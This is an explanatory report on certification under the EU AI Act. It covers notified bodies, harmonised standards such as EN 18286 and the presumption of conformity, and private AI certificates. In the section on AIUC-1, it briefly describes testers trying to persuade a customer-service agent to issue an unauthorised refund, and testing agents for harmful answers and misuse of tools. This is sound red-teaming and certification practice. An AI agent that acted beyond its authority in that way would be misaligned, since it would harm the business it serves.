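A certificate can also be suspended or withdrawn because of problems at the notified body that issued it. A notifying authority that suspects a notified body of not meeting its obligations must investigate, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If it does, the notified body has ten days to tell its customers. The authority also reviews the certificates and orders the notified body to suspend or withdraw any that the body should not have issued.

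Sound certificates can stay valid after a suspension or restriction, for example if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problems. After a full withdrawal, they stay valid for nine months, but only if an authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no such risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take them over immediately. That authority can extend this period in steps of three months, up to a total of twelve.

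A notified body that chooses to stop certifying must normally give a year's notice, and its certificates can then remain valid for nine months if another notified body accepts responsibility for them. These arrangements all depend on another notified body having the right codes and spare capacity. In a field with only one or two assessors, a provider could lose its certificate even though nothing is wrong with its product.

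### When a public authority is the assessor

Market surveillance authorities act as the notified body for biometric systems meant for police, immigration and asylum authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, does the same for systems meant for those institutions. Private certifiers paid by the maker therefore do not assess sensitive police software. But the authority that approved a system would later have to handle complaints about it, and might be reluctant to find fault with its own decision.

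The 2026 amendments created another public role in Article 75(1e) by making the AI Office responsible for any required third-party assessment of the AI systems it supervises. The Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems in policing, border control, finance and justice. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Given the exceptions, the systems it assesses will mostly be biometric.

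If a company uses its own general-purpose model to build a system that infers callers' emotions from their voices, it applies to the Commission. Under the normal procedure, it would pick a notified body itself. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body that acts on its behalf, and can take the work away with immediate effect if that body does it badly.

The company still pays the notified body directly. The amendments do not specify whether the company may request a particular body. If the Commission chooses, this will be an improvement, since an assessor has less reason to please a customer that cannot switch to a competitor. A shortage of assessors would still be a problem, though, because the Commission can assign the work only to bodies designated under the Act.

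In exceptional cases, a system can be used before its assessment is finished. Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to permit this for a limited time, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life, but only if the authority itself concludes that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, police can start using a system without permission, as long as they request it during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. For products in Section A of Annex I, only the exceptions in the laws covering those products apply.

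### Could a university laboratory or a non-EU firm qualify?

The university that gave the hiring tool its "safe AI" seal cannot issue an official certificate for it, because no notified body can assess hiring tools. Article 31 does not bar universities from certifying medical imaging or face identification systems, but most university laboratories would have to change fundamentally to meet its requirements.

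A university laboratory usually has no legal personality of its own, so the applicant would be the whole university. That creates problems with independence. The computer science department may be developing diagnostic software with a hospital, and other professors may be advising companies on theirs. The university may also use high-risk AI itself, for example to monitor exams, and it would struggle to argue that it needs such a system to certify AI.

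The obvious solution is a separate company with its own management, insurance and permanent staff. Permanent staff matter because a certificate may need auditing for three or four years, about as long as PhD students stay. Staff would be bound by professional secrecy, so researchers used to publishing their results could not simply publish a flaw they found in a customer's system. The company would also have to examine any funding from AI companies, because it must be independent of a provider's competitors as well as of the provider.

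A university that does not want to go this far could carry out specialised tests for a notified body, which would bear the responsibility and issue the certificate. As a subcontractor, the laboratory would still have to meet the conditions of Article 31, and a notifying authority might judge it strictly if its university builds AI. This is still the more realistic option for researchers who have a good method for measuring bias but do not want to run a certification business.

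One option for a testing firm from outside the EU is to set up a company in a member state and apply like anyone else. The European company needs its own competent staff, even if it subcontracts some tests to its parent. If the parent develops high-risk AI or advises companies that do, the firm would also have to show that the European company can judge independently.

The other option is Article 39, which allows assessors from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies. They must meet the Article 31 conditions or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Governments negotiate these agreements, so a firm cannot arrange one itself. An agreement on other goods would probably not be enough unless it also covered the assessment of AI. A very good American or Japanese laboratory may therefore find it quicker to open a European subsidiary than to wait for an agreement.

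### Too few authorities and too few assessors

The rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. The Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had done so only in part, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither. Germany, home to several of the best-known testing companies, was still waiting for its parliament to pass the necessary law.

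An assessor in a country without a notifying authority has nowhere to apply. This is less of a problem for products already covered by a safety law, because the authority that handles notifications under that law also takes single applications under the AI Act unless the member state chooses another. The problem is worse for biometrics because no older authority can step in. The biometric rules start on 2 December 2027, which leaves a year from now to name the missing authorities, designate assessors and examine the first systems.

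*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the association as representing bodies that certify medical devices, so its members stand to gain from quick and simple designations. The warning is still credible, because the European Union gave delays in setting up authorities and assessment frameworks as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

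The European Commission planned guidelines on the competences and designation of assessors under the Act. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, had assessment before sale on its agenda in September 2026. Neither step adds people who can test an emotion-recognition system, and such people are probably the scarcest resource. Testing firms compete for them with AI companies, which tend to pay better.

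The planned revision of the 2008 product framework would automatically change only some of the rules for AI certifiers. New accreditation rules in Regulation 765/2008 would also apply to the accreditation of AI assessors. But the AI Act has its own rules on notified bodies in Articles 28 to 39, and better model clauses in the framework would not change those unless lawmakers also amended the Act.

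TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, has proposed an EU compliance agency. One argument for more central control is that 27 countries each decide how strictly to check certifiers whose certificates count throughout the EU, so the laxest authority puts buyers in every country at risk. But TÜV-Verband represents certifiers, and established ones could benefit if a new agency made it harder for cheaper rivals to compete.

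Article 37 already requires the Commission to investigate where there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's designation itself. It would be worth seeing how the Commission uses this power before creating an agency to do something similar.

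## How does following a standard create a presumption of compliance?

Many of the AI Act's requirements are vague, such as the rule that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells face-identification software has to turn that into a measurable limit, such as how often the software may mistake a passer-by for someone on the watchlist. A notified body that examines the software faces the same problem. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. If a company follows one, its system is also presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, but only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette. This presumption of conformity dates back to the New Approach.

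By early December 2026, only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on providers' quality management, appeared to have reached that stage. It shows how the process works and how few questions a single standard settles.

### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process by requesting a standard. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, on 22 May 2023 (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). That was more than a year before the AI Act became law. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act, decision C(2025) 3871 (mandate M/613).

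The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas. Eight cover all the Section 2 requirements for the AI system itself except technical documentation. The other two are the provider's quality management and conformity assessment.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. The officials explain the law and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

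The standards organisations then vote on the final text. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 was CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). The formal vote on the standard closed on 11 June 2026, according to its page in an online shop, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

Adoption gave the standard no effect under the AI Act, because the Commission still had to assess it. In some other fields the Commission relies on outside consultants for this, but for AI it uses its own staff in the AI Office, with help from its research centre. The Commission described the checklist they use in a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman. For instance, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. About a dozen officials had tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and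 found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

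The last step is easy to overlook. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced the standard as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and said it "changes everything", but it had not yet changed anything legally. A company that followed every clause in August had a well-organised quality system but no presumption of compliance. By late October, the same system put the company in a better legal position.

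### What the presumption does

A provider must normally show that its system meets the requirements. If the provider follows a cited standard, the system is presumed to comply, and the authority has to show that it does not.

Suppose the Commission had cited a standard on logging, and the company behind the hiring tool had followed it. An authority could not reject the tool's logs just because it preferred a different format. It could still test the tool, and if it found that the logs left out events the Act requires them to record, the presumption would fail on that point. If the authority found that the company had not actually followed the standard, the presumption would never have applied.

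Like the 1985 resolution, the Act provides for cases where a compliant product turns out to be dangerous. Under Article 82, an authority can demand action against a compliant system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the standard is at fault, Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its citation.

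Unlike a certificate, a presumption applies without anyone checking first. The company follows the standard and says so in its technical documentation. It can pay a certifier to confirm that it follows the standard, which may persuade a customer or an inspector, but Article 40 does not require this. A company that does not follow the standard gets no presumption, even if it has a certificate.

Companies can still prove compliance without following the standards. This may be the better choice for an unusual product, because a standard written for typical systems may not suit it. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, since buying it costs less than developing and defending an alternative.

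### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for Article 17, which notified bodies use to check a provider's quality management system. The article requires procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The system must also make clear which managers and staff are responsible for what.

A harmonised standard's exact coverage is set out in the annex that maps its clauses to the law, which in European standards is usually Annex ZA. The Commission says that every standard it cites for the AI Act will have such an annex. If the annex lists no matching clause for part of Article 17, the company has to show compliance with that part in another way. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions, so the citing decision needs checking too.

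This mapping matters because the same subjects come up twice in the Act, once as procedures the company must have and once as properties the system must have. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which reports the views of the European consumer body ANEC, mentions that EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A reader could easily conclude that a company following the standard has dealt with all four. The difference looks like this for the hiring tool:

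| Subject | Article 17: what the company must have | Articles 9 to 15: what must be true of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A risk management system within its quality system | The remaining risk to applicants is acceptable |
| Data | Procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data | The training CVs are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Testing | A plan for which tests to run and how often | The tool's accuracy is appropriate for its purpose |
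| Records | A system for keeping documents | The tool automatically logs relevant events |

EN 18286 is a standard for a company's quality management system, not for the AI systems it sells. A company could follow it fully, testing a hiring tool on schedule and recording the results, and still sell a tool that ranks women too low.

EN 18286 still helps the company with the first of the three checks in internal control, which is whether its quality management system complies with Article 17. The company now has an officially recognised way to build that system. The standard also helps the face-identification company, because its notified body has to examine the same thing. But it offers little help with the other two checks, or with anything the notified body has to decide about the software itself.

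### Does Article 40 cover quality management at all?

EN 18286 may not create a presumption of compliance even for Article 17, despite what the announcements suggest. Under Article 40(1), high-risk AI systems that conform to cited standards are presumed to meet the requirements "set out in Section 2". Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems ends with Article 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3, which sets out the duties of providers and others.

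The European Commission's request does not resolve the problem, because its fourth recital ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 even though the request also asks for a standard on quality management.

One can read Article 40 broadly, so that the presumption of compliance also covers Article 17. The Commission requested a standard for Article 17, assessed it and cited it, and the usual purpose of citing a standard is to create a presumption. If the presumption stopped at Article 15, the citation would have hardly any legal effect, and it would be odd for the Commission to go through that procedure for so little.

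Three points support the literal reading, though. Lawmakers expressly extended a presumption to quality management in Article 8 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so they could have done the same in the AI Act. They also extended Article 40 itself to certain duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, so they were not thinking only of products. And the Commission cannot widen the Act through an implementing decision.

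This is probably an oversight. The system of harmonised standards was built for products, so a quality management standard is bound to fit it badly. Under one item on the Commission's checklist, a standard should even set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources.

The gap probably won't matter much in everyday supervision. A national authority would have little credibility if it argued that a quality system built to the Commission's chosen standard was inadequate without pointing to a specific defect. The gap could matter in court, where a competitor or a customer has no reason to show the same restraint. Until lawmakers or judges settle the question, a careful provider should treat EN 18286 as very good evidence that it complies with Article 17 and keep enough records to prove compliance without the presumption.

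### The missing standards

No standard seems to have been cited yet for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. When the standards organisations published EN 18286 in July 2026, they presented risk management, cybersecurity and logging as parts of a wider set of standards that would support the Act. The requested standards on datasets, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment had not been cited either. The Commission had told the Ombudsman in February that it was worried about the delays and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) give late standards as one reason for the Digital Omnibus.

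This is mostly an inconvenience for the hiring-tool company, which can use internal control with or without standards. If an authority disagrees with its methods and thresholds, the company will have no presumption of compliance to rely on.

Without harmonised standards or common specifications for the Section 2 requirements, the face-identification company needs a notified body. Following EN 18286 does not remove this need, because complying with a quality-management standard does not show that the software itself meets those requirements.

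A company's position could be less clear by the time the rules start in December 2027. Suppose the Commission has by then cited standards on logging and human oversight but none on accuracy. The rule for toys clearly rules out self-assessment when there is such a gap, but Article 43(1), on biometrics, is less explicit. It is safer to assume that a company can assess itself only if standards cover every requirement. A company might argue that it has applied every harmonised standard there is, but this argument is weak because it would let the company judge its own system's accuracy precisely because nobody had agreed how to measure it.

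EN 18286 took about a year to get from its October 2025 draft to citation. If the other standards take as long, drafts at the same stage would have to be ready about now to be cited by 2 December 2027, and companies would still need time to apply them. A company that plans to assess its own biometric software at the end of 2027 is relying on several committees to work faster than they have so far, and would be sensible to talk to prospective notified bodies in the meantime.

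A full set of standards would let makers of biometric software skip the outside assessment, so the industry has a strong reason to want the standards finished. The Commission also has a strong reason to assess them carefully, because if it cites a weak accuracy standard, there may be no notified body involved to notice the problem.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself as a fallback. It can do this only if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, such as a standard that pays insufficient attention to fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no suitable standard and not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

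Common specifications create the same kind of presumption as a cited standard, but a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal any overlapping specifications.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help the hiring-tool company choose its tests but would not let the face-identification company assess itself.

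The Commission is understandably reluctant to announce its own specifications as a fallback, because some of the experts in JTC 21 might then stop working on the standards. But specifications also take time to prepare, so the Commission will have to decide fairly soon if it wants them to be of any use in December 2027.

### What else helps to prove compliance

Companies can point to several other documents when they claim to comply with the Act. Some have a legal effect similar to that of a cited standard, usually for one narrow requirement.

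| Document or fact | Effect for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumption, for the requirements it covers |
| Harmonised standard not yet cited | No presumption |
| Common specifications | Presumption, for the requirements they cover |
| Training and testing on data from the setting where the system will be used | Presumption, only for the rule that data must suit that setting |
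| Certificate or statement of conformity under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme | Presumption, only for the cybersecurity requirements it covers |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act | Deemed compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, on conditions |
| Code of practice | No presumption |
| Exit report from a regulatory sandbox | No presumption, but assessors must take it into account |
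| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No presumption |

The presumption about data in Article 42(1) is unusual because it involves no standard. If the hiring-tool company trained and tested its software on applications from the country and type of job the software is meant for, authorities must presume that the data suits that setting. The presumption does not cover errors or bias in the data, which the Act treats separately.

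Under Article 42(2), a cybersecurity certificate creates a presumption of compliance only if it comes from a scheme set up under the EU's Cybersecurity Act and the Commission has published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal. A certificate from an ordinary security firm does not create this presumption, even if the work behind it is equally good.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system covered by both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires. The last condition matters because AI can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot, for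 example by tampering with its training data, so dealing only with passwords and software updates is not enough.

Standards for that law are also still pending. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of the law's requirements start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules for systems such as the hiring tool, so companies will be preparing for both at once.

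An exit report from a regulatory sandbox creates no presumption of compliance, but it can still help a company. The company receives the report after developing or testing its system under an authority's supervision. Article 57 requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take the report positively into account, so that an assessment can go faster. They can still reach a different conclusion from the sandbox authority.

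Codes of practice are voluntary guides for other parts of the Act, such as the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission sees the presumption of conformity as an advantage of standards over these codes.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI, causes the most confusion because many companies already hold a certificate for it and its subject is similar to that of EN 18286. The Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act. ISO management standards broadly define risk as anything uncertain that may affect an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. A hiring tool that quietly rejects good applicants harms them but may pose little risk to its maker's objectives. The maker can reuse much of its ISO paperwork when it applies EN 18286, but has to review it with the applicants in mind.

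### Do private committees write the law?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, yet a standard they write can determine whether a company must prove that its system complies or an authority must prove that it doesn't. For face identification, it can also determine whether anyone outside the company examines the software. Critics argue that this amounts to lawmaking without the openness people expect of lawmakers. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened their argument.

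The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), began with a damaged building in Ireland. The builder blamed the stone a supplier had sold it to fill the foundations, and the dispute partly concerned a harmonised standard for such material. In October 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard, once cited, formed part of EU law. It stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting of such standards. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of good enough quality under the sales contract. If a customer sues over a bad AI system, the court may therefore reach a different conclusion from the one an authority would reach.

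In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, on toys and on nickel, and the Commission refused because of copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the rules that apply to them. The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted. The European Commission (2024) has since acknowledged in a decision that people may request access to harmonised standards under the EU's transparency rules.

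Online shops still sell EN 18286. But the Commission itself says that a standard becomes part of EU law when it is cited. A rejected job applicant who wants to know how the maker of a hiring tool is supposed to manage complaints should therefore now have a good case for getting a copy from the Commission.

Neither judgment settled what the public may know about how standards are drafted. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the drafting of AI standards, arguing that a few large companies dominated it. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Anjinho (2025), the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September and asked to inspect Commission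 documents.

The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results, but said it may not interfere in the technical content as long as a standard follows the law. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the Court's ruling on access does not apply to them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are their main users.

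The Commission also disputed that industry dominates. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU also funds some of this participation. It pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, although those sums cover standards of every kind.

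CEN and CENELEC defend harmonised standards mainly on the grounds that they give companies legal certainty and turn legislation into something engineers can apply. They can also point to ANEC, which says it has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and to their mandatory annual reports on matters such as transparency, most recently CEN (2026). The Commission says they have made extra efforts to inform the public in the case of AI. But their internal rules remain restrictive. Working documents are supposed to stay among the participating organisations, and experts who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part or whom those people work for.

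Industry does have to be involved, because a standard that nobody can apply is useless. Public comments, the Commission's assessment and the possibility of a formal objection are real safeguards. The questionnaire figure is a much less convincing reply. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. A head count also doesn't measure influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years and a small charity usually cannot.

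The Commission told the campaigners that the responsible department does not receive agendas and minutes directly and holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet Commission officials attend the meetings, and five of them have access to the committee's folders. The folders may indeed not contain the affiliations, but then the Commission is supervising the drafting of rules on fundamental rights without knowing who employs the people drafting them.

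Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho had still asked the Commission for more openness. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

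The demand to disclose experts' affiliations is the hardest to refuse. Article 40 of the Act requires a balanced representation of interests in standardisation, and outsiders cannot judge that balance without knowing whom the experts work for. A list of employers and clients would reveal no draft text, so it seems unlikely to hurt sales of the standards. The case for publishing full minutes is less clear, because experts might then make their frank remarks outside the meetings.

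Openness would not settle how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women, which is a moral question. A committee decides this if the standard sets a limit, but the company decides if the standard only requires it to set a limit and write it down. In that case, the presumption may protect a poor choice. Elected lawmakers could have set such limits in the Act but mostly did not. Common specifications would at least make the Commission answerable for the limits, although it would probably need many of the same experts to write them.

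## What do private and academic AI certificates attest?

No notified body can assess the hiring tool, so a company that wants an outside assessment has to buy a private one. The resulting certificate creates no presumption of conformity. Its value depends on what the assessors examined and whether anybody checks them.

### How a certification scheme works

The university behind the "safe AI" seal owns the scheme, so it writes the rules. It also chose the criteria, supplied the assessors and issued the seal. Larger schemes divide these jobs. ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, but does not certify anyone. Commercial certifiers audit companies against the standard and compete for their business. These certifiers cannot rewrite the criteria to please a customer, but they can interpret them generously.

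The rules should also settle what the assessors examine, such as one version of the software or the company's procedures, and how they pick their samples, since they can't check everything. LRQA, a certifier, warns its clients in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* that an area can have problems even if the audit found none there, because auditors only look at samples.

A certificate needs an expiry date as well as follow-up checks, or it may remain valid after the software it describes no longer exists. Outsiders also need somewhere to complain, since a job applicant, for example, may run into a fault that the assessors' sample missed. The scheme needs a public register too, because withdrawing a certificate protects buyers only if they hear about it.

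Finally, somebody should have checked the assessor. Accreditation bodies use a different standard for each kind of certifier:

| What the certifier certifies | Standard for the certifier | A typical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | The person who decides on the certificate took no part in the evaluation |
| Management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | A two-stage audit, then surveillance at least once a year |
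| Persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | The certifier assesses the person's competence against a published scheme |

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements, including requirements on competence, for firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies have begun to use it. India's accreditation body, NABCB, has added the new requirements to a form that applicants fill in, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Certificates for individuals are separate. PECB, which certifies professionals, lets successful candidates call themselves a "PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor", but this title gives no status to the companies they audit.

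ISO/IEC 17065 and 17021-1 both forbid certifiers from consulting for the clients they certify. But an accreditation covers only a stated activity. A firm accredited to audit management systems can also sell a seal it created, which the accreditation does not cover.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 auditors look at

Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) explains that the standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover matters such as leadership, planning and support. An annex adds 38 controls, such as assessing how an AI system affects people. The company decides which controls it needs and explains its choices in a document called the statement of applicability.

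LRQA's auditors normally visit twice before the firm issues a certificate. On the first visit, which usually lasts two days, they read the company's policies, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and interview top management. The second visit usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. On this visit, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. Someone at LRQA's office then independently reviews the result.

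After that, LRQA normally returns every six months and renews the certificate every three years. If the auditors find a major failure during a surveillance visit, they come back to check the correction, normally within three months. This is the first step towards suspension. They can leave minor weaknesses until the next visit.

At the hiring-tool company, an auditor would ask who assessed the tool's effects on applicants and what happened to the complaints. If company policy requires a bias test before every release, the auditor would pick a few releases and ask for the test records. The auditor would not normally swap the names on a thousand CVs to see what the tool does. LRQA lists controls, committees, risk assessments and complaint handling under "functional testing", although the term sounds like testing the software.

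The standard also sets no limit on how often an AI system may be wrong, but there is still a good argument for certifying the process. A test result applies to the version tested, and AI software may change every few weeks. A company that reliably tests each release will probably catch a fault that appears after the auditors have left. So the certificate provides some evidence about future versions, which a one-off product test does not, but its evidence about any particular version is indirect.

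### Reading a published certificate

Automation Anywhere develops software that automates office work, including AI agents. In a certificate dated 21 October 2025, the certifier A-LIGN (2025) confirms that the company "has a Management System according to ISO/IEC 42001". According to the scope statement, the products this system supports include all the AI-based automation software the company delivers to customers, its "custom homegrown models", and language models it gets through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

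A-LIGN certified how Automation Anywhere manages the models on this list, though a hurried buyer could think it tested them all. For a model from another developer, that could mean checking that Automation Anywhere has a procedure for choosing suppliers and follows it. If the model invents a figure in a customer's invoice the next day, the certificate is still correct, provided Automation Anywhere handles the error as its procedures require.

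Other companies' certificates have narrower scopes. In November 2024 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate covering four of its services, including Bedrock, which offers models from many developers. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. It describes the certificate carefully, as independent confirmation that it "is taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" in AI. It also names its certifier, Schellman, and the American body that accredited Schellman. Customers cannot rely on the certificate for AWS services outside the listed scope.

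### Certificates that involve testing the system

Four other schemes cover products instead of management systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, runs AIUC-1 for AI agents and links it to insurance. UL Solutions, a testing firm known for the UL mark on electrical goods, certifies products that contain AI. The testing firm TÜV AUSTRIA built its Trusted AI scheme with academics, and the engineers' society IEEE runs the CertifAIEd ethics mark. In each case, the company seeking the certificate pays for it.

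| Scheme | What the assessors examine | Who assesses and who issues | How long the result stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent and the controls around it | Auditors check the controls; AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate | 12 months, with new tests at least every 3 months |
| UL 3115 | A product with AI in it | UL Solutions does both | Under UL's usual practice, as long as follow-up checks go well |
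| Trusted AI | One machine-learning application, for defined uses | TÜV AUSTRIA, using criteria developed with research partners | Until the date on the certificate, for those uses |
| CertifAIEd | A product's conformity to ethical criteria | Assessors authorised by IEEE; full certification carries IEEE's mark | The registry listing requires a yearly fee |

AIUC-1 involves the most frequent testing. The July 2026 version, which AIUC attached to its *Response to Consultation*, requires outside experts to test agents at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and misuse of tools. For example, a tester might try to persuade a customer-service agent to issue a refund it has no authority to give. Fin, which sells such an agent, says a company must continue these tests to keep its certificate.

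The voice-AI company ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that the certificate made it possible to insure them. The number of tests is not very informative without the failure rate and the pass mark, because a few hundred difficult attacks can reveal more than thousands of easy ones. AIUC describes some controls as optional, including flagging high-risk answers for human review and the means to intervene while the agent is working. A buyer who cares about these controls has to read the audit report to see whether they were covered.

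Trusted AI certification covers a narrower claim and has a clearer statistical basis. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) set out the method in a white paper from TÜV AUSTRIA, Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) and other partners. The scheme has requirements for secure software development, ethics and data protection, but its distinctive part is what TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) calls functional trustworthiness. Assessors set a minimum performance level based on the risk, then test the system on an independent sample of data.

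Suppose the hiring tool is allowed to misread at most 1% of CVs. The testers draw 300 new CVs at random from the kind of applications the tool will handle, and it reads them all correctly. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is lower. To show in the same way that the tool makes fewer than one error in 100,000 CVs, they would need about 300,000 CVs, so this kind of testing works badly for rare disasters.

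The conclusion also applies only to the kind of data the testers sampled. An employer in another country, where people write CVs differently, cannot rely on it. This is presumably why TÜV AUSTRIA certifies applications for defined uses. It started with supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, because its problems are clearly defined. A tool that learned from recruiters' past decisions could qualify. A chatbot that writes free text is much harder to test this way, because there is often no single correct answer to compare its output with.

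### Who writes the criteria, and who profits

The academics in Linz helped to develop the method, but TÜV AUSTRIA's name is on the certificate. JKU's *Zertifizierung von Machine Learning Systemen* lists the work as a funded research project and names TÜV AUSTRIA in its title. Several of the people who wrote the white paper also work for TÜV AUSTRIA or for TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture that helped to build the scheme. These ties don't make the statistics wrong, but a buyer should not treat the university's involvement as a second, independent opinion on a certified product.

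Academics can also supply criteria without issuing certificates. In 2021 Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published a catalogue for assessing AI that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and privacy. A developer can use it to organise its own evidence, and a certifier can build a scheme on it, but working through the catalogue does not by itself earn a company a certificate from Fraunhofer.

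AIUC has a more serious conflict of interest. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also accredits the auditors. Its accreditation is therefore weaker than accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, where certifiers answer to an outside accreditation body. BSI, the British standards and certification firm, holds accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 and also audits the operational controls for AIUC-1, so a buyer could easily confuse the two kinds of accreditation.

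AIUC also helps its customers to pass. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC's team looks for gaps, works with the customer to close them, and then tests the agent. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, stresses that it only assesses and never advises. But the auditor's report goes to AIUC, as Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains, and AIUC issues the certificate. If AIUC's help counts as consultancy, as it very much seems to, a certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 could not work this way.

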